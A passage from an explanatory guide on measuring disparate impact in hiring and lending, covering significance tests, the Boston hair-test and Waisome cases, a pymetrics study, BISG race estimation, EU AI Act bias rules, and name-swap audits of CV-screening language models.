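Pooling works only if the practice stayed the same, so a model that a vendor retrained halfway through the year may need separate figures for each version. The analyst should also compare applicants within each vacancy before adding up the results, as with jobs P and Q earlier. But a defendant can make almost any disparity look insignificant by dividing the data into small enough pieces.

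### Boston's hair test and the demand for practical significance

The last of the three cases in the table, where the gap is almost certainly real but tiny, is the hardest. US courts disagree about how to treat such a gap, and *Jones* is the leading decision in claimants' favor.

The Boston Police Department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers whom the department had fired after positive tests for cocaine, denied using it. They argued that the test produced false positives with hair common among Black people. The department disputed this, but both sides accepted the counts, including these:

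| Year | Black employees testing positive | White employees testing positive | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15 of 521 | 10 of 1,491 | 3.43 |
| 2001 | 3 of 530 | 3 of 1,404 | 0.81 |
| 2002 | 15 of 532 | 4 of 1,375 | 4.41 |
| 2003 | 6 of 529 | 3 of 1,260 | 2.01 |
| 2006 | 5 of 522 | 2 of 1,289 | 1.95 |
| 1999 to 2006 | 55 of 4,222 | 30 of 10,835 | 7.14 |

Only three of the eight years passed the threshold of 1.96, but the eight years together far exceeded it. When the counts are this small, the choice of method can change whether a year is significant. The z formula above would give about 2.5 for 2006 instead of 1.95, making it a fourth significant year, but seven positive results are too few for that formula to be reliable.

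The department objected to combining the years because it had tested many of the same people repeatedly, so the results were not independent. This could be a serious objection. If one officer's hair reliably causes a false positive, eight tests of that officer provide much less information than tests of eight different officers. The objection failed because the department raised it too late and never showed how much the repeated testing affected the results.

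Its main argument was about the size of the difference. About 98.7% of Black employees and 99.7% of white employees passed, a ratio of 0.99. The trial judge, George O'Toole, thought the disparity had to be "sufficiently substantial" to raise an inference of causation (Califano and Kappelman, 2012), and he relied on the four-fifths rule to decide that it wasn't. But Black employees were 4.7 times as likely to test positive, and those who did could lose their jobs.

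The First Circuit reversed, holding that claimants who prove statistical significance need not also prove practical significance, meaning that the difference is large enough to matter. The court knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, and feared that judges would ask whether a disparity felt large enough to sue over, with unpredictable results. It acknowledged that the Guidelines refer to practical significance, that a minute disparity is unlikely to reveal a hidden intention to discriminate, and that trying to remove one may make things worse. Whether a difference is large enough to matter also depends on the harm, since a small rise in deaths may be reason to reject a drug when the same rise in mild side effects would not be.

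They also thought two other hurdles would keep out trivial cases. Proving a small disparity usually takes more data than a claimant can get. And if the employer justifies its practice, the claimant must show that an alternative would reduce the disparity, which is hard when the disparity is already small.

Other appeals courts have required more. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 89.6% of white candidates and 78.1% of Black candidates passed a written exam for promotion to police sergeant. The gap was 2.68 standard deviations, but the ratio of the pass rates was 0.87, and the federal appeals court in New York considered the difference too limited. Only 64 Black candidates had sat the exam, and two more passes among them would have reduced the gap to about two standard deviations. Maatman and Riley (2014) identify the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and neighbouring states, as another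 court that differs from the First. However, DCI Consulting, in *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*, cites a 2001 ruling about police officers in Chicago that was similar to *Jones*.

The result in *Jones* is easier to defend than its general rule. A test that makes one group nearly five times as likely to face dismissal has an obvious practical effect, and it passed the four-fifths rule only because the trial judge compared pass rates. But the judges' first safeguard has weakened since 2014, because a vendor as large as Workday now handles hundreds of millions of applications a year. With 100 million people in each group and selection rates around 30%, a gap of about 0.013 percentage points, or one applicant in nearly 8,000, would be statistically significant.

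In the third row of the table, the pass rates are 30% for men and 29.5% for women. A court that follows *Jones* should find that the claimant has met the first step, while one that follows *Waisome* would probably find that she hasn't. The gap matters to the 500 more women, out of 100,000, who would have passed at the men's rate. But an employer with a reasonably accurate model should win at the next step unless the claimant can show a better alternative. To prove with a new test that another model halves the gap, she would need more than 500,000 people in each group.

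A software vendor can use a cheaper method, running both models on the same applicants and examining only those whose results change, which removes most of the luck from the comparison. The second safeguard in *Jones* is therefore easier to meet for claimants against an algorithm than it was for Boston's officers, provided the claimants can get the vendor to run the test. This safeguard seems the right place to deal with tiny gaps, because a gap's small size is a poor reason to keep it if the vendor can remove it at almost no cost.

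The Boston case continued for years after the officers won on the statistics. The First Circuit sent it back for the trial judge to consider the two remaining steps. In December 2016, the appeals judges accepted that the hair test was job related and consistent with business necessity, according to NT Lakis' *Hair testing ruling by First Circuit illustrates challenge of defending selection practice*. They left a jury to decide whether the department should have adopted the officers' alternative of following positive hair tests with random urine tests.

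### False alarms from many comparisons

At a 5% significance threshold, tests of a fair process produce a false alarm one time in 20 on average. An analyst who tests 20 fair vacancies has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Searching across ages, ethnic groups, job titles and quarters can easily involve hundreds of tests, and a claimant who presents only the most extreme result gives the court a misleading p-value.

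The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value must be below 0.25% instead of 5%. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but it also misses many real disparities.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the results that an analyst reports as significant, on average. She ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 5%. She then finds the last one that is below its limit, and reports that result and every one ranked above it. Suppose tests of five jobs produce these p-values:

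| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 60% | 5% | 1% |

Benjamini–Hochberg finds a disparity in the first three jobs, and Bonferroni only in the first.

Whether a court should require a correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the claimant chose what to test. A woman who applied for one job and tests only that job for disparity has made one comparison, even if the employer had 500 other vacancies. If her lawyers tested every vacancy and then looked for a client who had applied for the one with the largest disparity, they should correct for the number of vacancies they tested.

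### Four million applications through one vendor

Researchers who study a whole vendor can't avoid multiple comparisons. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, whose software screened job applicants by their performance in online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

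Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. Pymetrics recommended applicants whom the model scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not recommend about 42% of applications, and the researchers treat these as rejections because recruiters were unlikely to consider them further.

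Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the Black and white rates, is 0.90, so the company seems to pass the four-fifths rule. Its own researchers had earlier reached the same conclusion from combined data.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong calculation, because the Guidelines look at each job separately. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its overall rates could still be equal. They therefore tested each position that had at least 30 applicants with a recorded race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test gave at least 1.96, which is stricter than *Jones* requires. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction:

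| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removed most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but left most of those for Black and Asian applicants. If Black applicants had equal prospects everywhere, about 19 of the 772 tests (2.5%) would show a significant gap against them by chance, so luck can't plausibly explain 136. The 17 findings for white applicants are no more than chance could produce.

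The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward. Before correction, 31% of the computing and mathematical positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, compared with 8% of the sales positions. Sex made much less difference. The corrected tests found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

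These disparities arose even though the games contained no names or CVs and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Combining the figures had hidden them, much as adding two jobs together hid the disadvantage to women in an earlier example. The researchers recommend that auditors test each position separately, whereas New York City's guidance appears to combine positions.

The study also found that the same applicants were rejected repeatedly more often than independent decisions would produce. Pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a poor performance could affect her applications to several employers. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% from all ten. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment, in which economists sent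 some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. An expert who pools applications from one vendor should therefore not treat several rejections of the same person as independent evidence, which was the Boston department's objection.

The researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52, so the excess did not mean that anyone was unemployable. But applicants who applied only to positions connected to their actual choices would need about 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

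The largest weakness of the data is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low, because they could not count many of the affected people or test positions with few identifiable applicants. They are probably right about the totals, but the ratios could be too high or too low if people who reported their race performed differently from those who didn't. The tests also had limited statistical power and must have missed some real gaps, because Black applicants submitted only roughly 155,000 identifiable applications, or about 90 per position.

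The results also don't prove a legal violation. Many applicants lived outside the United States, where Title VII generally wouldn't protect them, and London was the most common city in the data. Some employers divided the scores into three or five bands instead of two, and the researchers don't know whom they eventually hired. The researchers also had no independent measure of whether the models predicted good performance, and couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory ones. A claimant who had applied to one of the 82 positions could use such figures to show a disparity, but the employer could still try to justify the model. The results also come from a single vendor, and pymetrics's games may behave differently from software that reads CVs.

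## Estimating race or sex when it was not recorded

Companies often know the result of every application but not the applicant's race, sex or age. Most applicants in the pymetrics data, for example, had not reported their race. An analyst must then estimate who belongs to which group, and any errors carry over into the impact ratio.

### Why the labels are missing

Lenders in the United States generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, according to *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending. The main exception is home mortgages, for which lenders must report race. The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate deliberately, but it also makes disparities harder to measure.

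The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European bank can compare its decisions on men and women far more easily than its decisions on ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from surnames doesn't avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) points out in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that even the organisation responsible may not notice indirect discrimination.

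### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act lets companies use sensitive data to look for bias. The exception used to be in Article 10(5) and covered only providers, meaning developers, of high-risk systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

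According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data "to the extent strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
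3. It controls and documents who has access.
4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed them.

Companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, may now do the same if a bias is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The exception already applies so that these providers can prepare.

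While the amendment was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited (National Law Review, 2026). The final text keeps the necessity test. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi still lists sensitive data among the safeguards that the amendments weaken or complicate. Claimants may also have trouble getting the labels, because a provider that follows the fourth and fifth conditions will keep them from outsiders and then delete them. A rejected applicant who sues two years later may find only the provider's record of why it needed them.

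### Combining a surname with an address

When race is missing, US analysts usually turn to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The CFPB's version works like this:

1. Look up the surname in a census list of 151,671 names, each of which at least 100 people held in 2000. The list gives the share of people with that name in each group.
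2. Locate the address in a small census area. For each group, find the share of all its adult members in the country who live in that area.
3. For each group, multiply the two shares.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

As a formula:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ sum of the same product for all groups

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's block:

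| | Share from surname | Relative chance of living in the block | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.60 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.4 ÷ 2.8 = 86% |
| White | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 ÷ 2.8 = 14% |

If Black adults are four times as likely as white adults to live on the block, and only these two groups live there, the block is about 41% Black, not 80%. This is because the country has far more white adults than Black adults (157.4 million and 27.5 million, by the CFPB's figures). An analyst who multiplied the surname shares by the block's percentages would get 51% instead of 86%. That would count the larger white population twice, since the surname shares already reflect it.

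The method assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This fails if, for example, Black people named Jones prefer a certain neighbourhood more than other Black people do. The census data have gaps too. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many minority names because they are rare.

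Sex is simpler to estimate. The CFPB used first names in Social Security records.

### How well the estimates match reported race

The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. It had to drop the other 12% of its original sample, nearly all because the applicant's surname was not on the list BISG uses.

An analyst can use the estimates in two ways. She can add up the probabilities, so that two people who are each 50% likely to be Black count as one Black applicant. Or she can set a cut-off and treat everyone above it as Black and everyone below it as not Black. The CFPB compared adding up with an 80% cut-off, and its tables also yield the results for a 50% cut-off, which is close to assigning each person to the likeliest group:

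| Group | Applicants who reported it | Error when adding up | Error with 50% cut-off | Error with 80% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | −4% | 0% | −9% |
| Black | 11,871 | +20% | −18% | −56% |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | +4% | −2% | −25% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8,646 | +11% | +2% | −14% |

The CFPB preferred adding up the probabilities. In the table, this came closer to the true totals than the 80% cut-off did, but the 50% cut-off came closer still for every group. Even an accurate total can include many of the wrong people. Of the 9,714 applicants with at least a 50% probability of being Black, 27% had reported another race. The method barely worked for Native Americans. Six applicants had at least an 80% probability of being Native American, and only one of them had reported being Native American.

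Adding up the estimated probabilities overcounted Black applicants, probably because mortgage applicants are whiter than the census population. Black people made up 12% of US adults but only 6% of mortgage applicants. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusts the estimates to match each state's population, but this adjustment can't fix the overcount when applicants differ from that population.

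*Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* (Zhang, 2018), by an economist at another US bank regulator, also used mortgage data. It found that BISG predicted reported race better than surnames alone, addresses alone or a simpler combination of the two.

### How errors change the disparity

Correctly counting the people in a group isn't enough to measure how the group fares. Suppose 1,000 people apply from Northside, each with an 80% probability of being Black, and 1,000 from Southside, each with a 20% probability. The probabilities are accurate, so 800 Northside applicants and 200 Southside applicants are Black. The other applicants are white.

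An analyst who assigns people to the likeliest group treats all of Northside as Black and all of Southside as white. One who uses probabilities counts each Northside applicant as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. The table shows the pass rates for Black and white applicants, with the impact ratio in brackets:

| What decides the results | True rates | Using probabilities | Using the likeliest group |
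|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants do equally badly in both areas | 30% and 50% (0.60) | 36% and 44% (0.83) | 34% and 46% (0.74) |
| Only the area matters | 34% and 46% (0.74) | 34% and 46% (0.74) | 30% and 50% (0.60) |
| The area matters, but Black applicants do 10 points better than their white neighbours | 37% and 43% (0.87) | 34% and 46% (0.74) | 30% and 50% (0.60) |

In the first row, using probabilities hides most of the disparity and raises the ratio above four-fifths, because it divides each area's results between the groups as if Black and white neighbours had done equally well. In the second row they did, so using probabilities gives the right answer, while assigning each person to their most likely group exaggerates the disparity. In the third row, both methods exaggerate it.

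Estimates based on accurate race probabilities therefore understate a disparity when Black applicants do worse than white applicants with the same surname and address, and overstate it when they do better. Understatement is probably more common where a system discriminates. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) reports that the usual methods often understate disparities, even when BISG predicts race well. So an employer that cites a ratio of 0.83 based on estimated race has not shown that the true ratio is above 0.8.

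The same paper proposes a correction called BIRDiE, which uses the differences between surnames within an area. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, people with one common surname are 90% Black and 32% of them pass, while people with another are 10% Black and 48% pass. An 80-point difference in the share who are Black goes with a 16-point difference in the pass rate, so the estimated gap between Black people and everyone else is 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 points. In a test on North Carolina voter records, BIRDiE cut the error in estimated racial differences by up to 84%. But it assumes that a surname affects the result only through race and the other factors in the model. An expert should hesitate to use it on software that reads CVs, which might respond to the names themselves.

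### The Ally settlement and its critics

BISG became controversial through a case about car loans. Ally, one of the largest US car lenders, set an interest rate for each borrower based on risk, then let the dealer charge more and share in the extra revenue. According to Goodwin's *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013), dealers could add up to 2.5 percentage points on loans of five years or less and 2 points on longer ones. The CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Ally's neutral markup policy led to higher prices for minority borrowers, but did not allege that Ally meant to discriminate.

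In December 2013, Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. The CFPB estimated that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid too much, and the Department of Justice estimated the average overcharge at $200 to $300 over the life of the loan. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the CFPB added up their BISG probabilities for each group, as Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016) describes. For example, a Ms. Smith in one Washington neighbourhood would have counted as 0.75 of a white borrower and 0.20 of a Black one. Ally settled without admitting the claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ally to Pay $98 Million to Settle Claims By CFPB, DOJ* (2013), so no court ruled on the method.

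The main criticism came from a study that the lenders' trade group AFSA commissioned. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, analysed about 8.2 million car loan contracts and concluded that BISG's errors probably overstated both the disparities and the harm. They wanted regulators to calculate harm only for borrowers with at least a 50% probability of belonging to a minority, and to verify the race of anyone who received money. They also wanted to control for location, credit tier and whether the car was new. With these adjustments, they wrote, the differences in markups were "largely explained". According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Study by consumer credit group takes issue with CFPB method* (2014), the study also tested BISG on people whose race was known and found that it often misidentified buyers as minorities.

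The critics are right that adding up can overcount, as the CFPB's own mortgage test had shown two months earlier. But the total harm also depends on the average overcharge, which BISG may understate. Suppose 10,000 Black borrowers each paid $300 too much, for a total of $3 million. A regulator that counts 12,000 borrowers but estimates the overcharge at $200 would put the total at only $2.4 million. The mortgage test's 20% overcount also may not apply to car loans, since car buyers probably resemble the general population more closely than mortgage applicants do.

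The demand for verification is harder to answer. Probabilities are good enough for estimating a total, but compensation goes to individuals, and some of the people BISG classifies as Black are white.

After the settlement, an economist named Lanning used BISG and again found racial disparities in car loans. AFSA objected in *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) that the method can be flawed. In 2018, Congress had revoked the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending but left the ban on credit discrimination unchanged.

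### Other ways to identify the groups

Asking people their race or sex gives the most reliable data, but many don't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. Courts readily use self-reported records when they are fairly complete. In the Boston hair-test case, both sides accepted the counts by race.

Claimants who have no access to the company's data can survey a sample of applicants about both their race and their result. The Black homeowners who sued the insurer State Farm in *Huskey* began with such a survey. But few claimants can afford a large sample, and rejected applicants may be more willing to reply than accepted ones. In *D.H.*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted a survey in which head teachers reported which pupils were Roma.

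Linking applicants to official records, such as the voter rolls that record race in several southern US states, can be very accurate. But it requires names and addresses, and it leaves out people who have moved or never registered.

Area figures are easy to obtain and often weak. The CFPB measured how closely each method tracked reported race, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Black | Hispanic |
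|---|---|---|
| Area alone | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Surname alone | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| BISG | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Surnames alone identify Hispanic applicants nearly as well as BISG does. The US Supreme Court relied on Spanish surnames to count Mexican American jurors in *Castaneda*, and the Federal Reserve has used a list of them to check car loans for discrimination. The plaintiffs in the *CoreLogic* tenant-screening case reached trial using broader population statistics.

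In *Clerveaux v. East Ramapo Central School District* (2021), a voting rights case, the Second Circuit upheld a trial judge's reliance on BISG to estimate how racial groups had voted. Meta also agreed to use a BISG-based method to reduce racial bias in showing advertisements, in a settlement with the Justice Department and the federal housing department. Some regulators require companies to estimate race for bias tests, while others forbid it.

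The best approach may be for a company to ask a random sample of its applicants for their race, compare the answers with the BISG estimates, and correct the estimates for everyone else.

### The proposal to end workforce reports

Employers in the United States may soon record less information about race and sex. Since 1966, the EEOC has required large private employers to report each year how many men and women of each racial group work in each type of job. This report, the EEO-1, now covers about 110,000 employers, made up of those with 100 or more workers and some smaller federal contractors. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 and similar reports from unions, schools and state and local governments.

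The commission argues that the reports may cause the discrimination they are supposed to reveal, because an employer that fears an investigation may hire by race to correct an imbalance. It also calls the racial categories arbitrary. People with origins in Southeast Asia, for example, counted as white in some reports of the 1970s and as Asian from 1978. The categories let analysts compare Asian workers with white workers but not Koreans with Indians.

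The EEOC argues that the Constitution lets the government classify people by race only for a compelling reason and by narrow means, but these reports cover every large employer, whether or not anyone has complained. The agency would rather request data when it investigates a particular complaint. It also cites its own costs, about $3.9 million a year for the EEO-1, and President Trump's 2025 order to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

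One objection to the constitutional argument is that counting workers by race gives nobody an advantage or a burden. A federal court in Texas distinguished between collecting such data and using it when it upheld the census's race questions in 2000. The plan to rely on investigations has a more practical flaw, because the EEOC also proposes to end the duty to keep the records behind the reports, and an investigator can't obtain labels that an employer never recorded.

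Losing the EEO-1 data would have only a modest direct effect on challenges to screening software, because the EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, and so can't be used to calculate a selection rate. But claimants would lose a source of data on who works in each occupation, which can help define a labour market, and employers would have one less reason to ask about race.

The EEOC scheduled a public hearing for 11 August 2026. It accepted comments until 24 August and had received 1,483 by the middle of that month. Employers must keep filing the reports unless the commission adopts a final rule.

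## Testing a system from outside with controlled applications

In an audit test, an outsider sends a system controlled inputs, such as fictitious job applications, to see whether a signal of group membership changes the result. For example, she can send an employer two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the responses. Because she writes the applications herself, she does not have to estimate anyone's race or sex. She also needs no records from the company, but the test usually addresses a narrower question than the one at issue under disparate-impact law.

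### Four designs

In the oldest design, two testers, one Black and one white, visit the same landlord, claim the same income and ask for the same kind of flat. Each pair of visits counts as one observation. The organiser picks landlords at random and tosses a coin to decide who goes first, since someone might rent the flat between the visits. Testers can notice how staff treat them in person, but no two people behave exactly alike.

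Matched written applications avoid that problem. Researchers write two CVs of equal quality, assign names to them at random and send both to the same vacancy, which is the unit of analysis. In a study of some 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies, a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by about 2 percentage points.

Researchers can use automated accounts to test websites that show different things to different people. The researcher creates user profiles, randomly assigns half of them a signal of group membership, and has software run the same searches with each. In 2015, Datta, Tschantz and Datta told Google that half of their 1,000 simulated users were men and half were women, then sent them all to job sites. Google showed the men an advertisement for coaching towards highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and the women 318 times.

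The unit of analysis here is the account, because the advertisements that one account sees are related. If each account sees m advertisements and the correlation between them is r, the effective sample size is the total number of advertisements divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 100 accounts, 20 advertisements each and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so the 2,000 advertisements carry about as much information as 417 independent ones.

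Small tests of this kind prove little. In December 2020, researchers for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tested four Dutch job sites by hand, using twelve invented profiles on each, and described the work as exploratory. With six male and six female profiles on a site, a vacancy would have to appear to five of the men and none of the women for Fisher's exact test to give a significant result.

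In the newest design, the researcher queries a model directly by submitting a CV, changing one detail, such as the applicant's name, and submitting it again. The CV is the unit of analysis, because a thousand queries about one CV still cover only one applicant. The researcher should draw names at random from a long list, or the result may reflect two particular names instead of two groups.

For matched pairs, the usual test is McNemar's. It ignores pairs in which both applications succeed or both fail, and asks whether the remaining pairs favour one group more than luck would explain:

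z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the first group's applicant succeeds, and c is the number in which only the second group's does. Suppose researchers send a pair of CVs to each of 400 vacancies. Both applicants hear back from 60 employers, and neither hears back from 290. Only the white applicant hears back from 35, and only the Black applicant from 15. The gap in callback rates is 20 ÷ 400, or 5 percentage points, and z is 20 ÷ √50 = 2.8, which is statistically significant. An analyst who ignored the matching and used the ordinary two-proportion test would get a z of 1.7, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

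The sample needed depends on how often the two applicants in a pair get different results. If that share is d and the true gap is g, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% threshold is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

For a five-point gap, this gives the following sample sizes. The accounts are unpaired, so their sample size comes from the formula for two separate groups.

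| Design | Unit | Test statistic | Assumption | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | Pair of visits | McNemar | 20% of pairs get different results | About 630 pairs |
| Written applications | Vacancy | McNemar | 15% of pairs get different results | About 470 vacancies |
| Automated accounts | Account | Two-proportion z | 25% and 20% see the advertisement | About 1,100 accounts per group |
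| Direct queries | CV | McNemar (paired t-test for scores) | 10% of pairs get different results | About 310 CVs |

Detecting a gap half as large requires roughly four times the sample. Direct queries cost almost nothing, so a researcher can test thousands of CVs, but few organisations could pay for 630 pairs of visits. A single employer rarely has 470 vacancies, so an audit by written application usually provides better evidence about a whole labour market than about any one defendant.

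### What a changed name cannot show

Changing only the name or photo on an application shows whether a system responds to that signal. This is close to a test for disparate treatment, because the two applicants are otherwise the same. Disparate impact concerns how real groups fare, given their actual differences in schooling, work history and address.

A system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose two models each screen 100 white and 100 Black applicants. The first accepts anyone who has done an internship, as 50 of the white applicants and 30 of the Black applicants have. The second screens for a certificate that 40 white and 50 Black applicants hold, but it also lowers the scores of applicants with Black-sounding names and so rejects 10 of the 50.

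| Model | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio | Black applicants who would pass only with a white-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internship | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Certificate and name | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 10 |

The first model would pass an audit test, although the employer would have to justify it under disparate-impact law. The second has a perfect impact ratio, yet ten people lost their chance because of their names. Those ten may have a disparate-treatment claim, which equal selection rates would not defeat. In the United States, the company could still dispute intent if nobody there knew what the model had learned.

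Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried to connect the two kinds of evidence. His method changes an applicant's sex, race and similar signals to those of the favoured group, scores the applicant again and flags any decision that changes. He tested it on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful application. 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women earned that much, an impact ratio of 0.36. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the ratio substantially but did not bring it to parity, because the inputs he had classed as merit, such as education and weekly hours, were correlated with group membership.

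Income is a poor stand-in for hiring, but the result supports the distinction in the table. His method is more useful for deciding whose rejection to review first, because checking 5% of the decisions found 55% of the people harmed by the group signals. The method works best on a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model may change its decision when it reads an identical CV twice, so one changed result proves nothing. McNemar's test can account for this because random changes should favour each group about equally often.

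### Audits of language models that read CVs

Researchers have run many name-swap experiments on language models, and the results conflict. Wilson and Caliskan published an influential one in 2024. Jiafu An and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks, and Rozado published others in 2025.

| Audit | Design | Result by sex | Result by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Three models that rank CVs by how closely their text matches a job description | Women's names favoured in 11.1% of tests | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests |
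| An and colleagues | Five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs | Women score higher | Black men score lower |
| Karvonen and Marks | Commercial and open models decide whom to interview, with realistic details about the employer | Women favoured | Black applicants favoured, with gaps of up to 12 points |
| Rozado | 22 models choose between a man and a woman for 70 occupations | Women chosen 56.9% of the time | Not tested |

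The percentages measure different things. The 85.1% in the first row is the share of statistical tests that significantly favoured white names, not the share of jobs that white applicants won. An and colleagues estimated that the score differences they found would change the chance of being hired by only about 1 to 3 percentage points at a given cut-off. A gap that small can be statistically significant every time if the experiment is large enough.

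Rozado's figure converts more easily into an impact ratio. Each pair contained one man and one woman, so the men's ratio was 43.1 ÷ 56.9 = 0.76, just below four-fifths. But he forced the models to choose between equally qualified applicants, which magnifies a slight preference. When the models rated the CVs separately, the difference almost disappeared. In the paired choices, they also picked the candidate listed first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so order mattered more than sex. Rozado controlled for this by presenting every pair twice with the names swapped, but it could distort the comparison between men and women if an employer listed applicants alphabetically.

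The disagreement about Black applicants is harder to resolve. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that compare texts, while the later audits tested instruction-following models whose developers had trained them to avoid offensive or biased answers. That training may have overcorrected in some settings. It can't be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and Marks reached a different conclusion about Black men than An and colleagues did, though both teams tested GPT-4o. Their prompts, CVs and decision rules differed, and any of these differences could have reversed a small effect.

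A claimant therefore shouldn't cite any of these audits as proof that AI in general favours or penalises her group. They do show that a model's output can change with the applicant's name, which may persuade a court to order tests of the system that rejected her. The models in the table are also old. A vendor that used one of them in 2025 has probably replaced it, and she needs evidence about the version that screened her application.

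### Why a test of the model may not describe the product

Karvonen and Marks provide the best evidence that the context in a prompt affects whether a system shows bias. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. The bias returned when they added the kinds of details real employers supply: a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

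A commercial product also handles applications before and after the model processes a CV. It may extract the text and delete the name, which would make a name-swap test of the model alone irrelevant. Deleting the name still leaves other signals, such as the applicant's college, which Karvonen and Marks found could also affect models' responses. The product may reject applicants based on their answer to a question on the form before their CV reaches the model. After the model scores a CV, a customer sets the cut-off and a recruiter may ignore the score.

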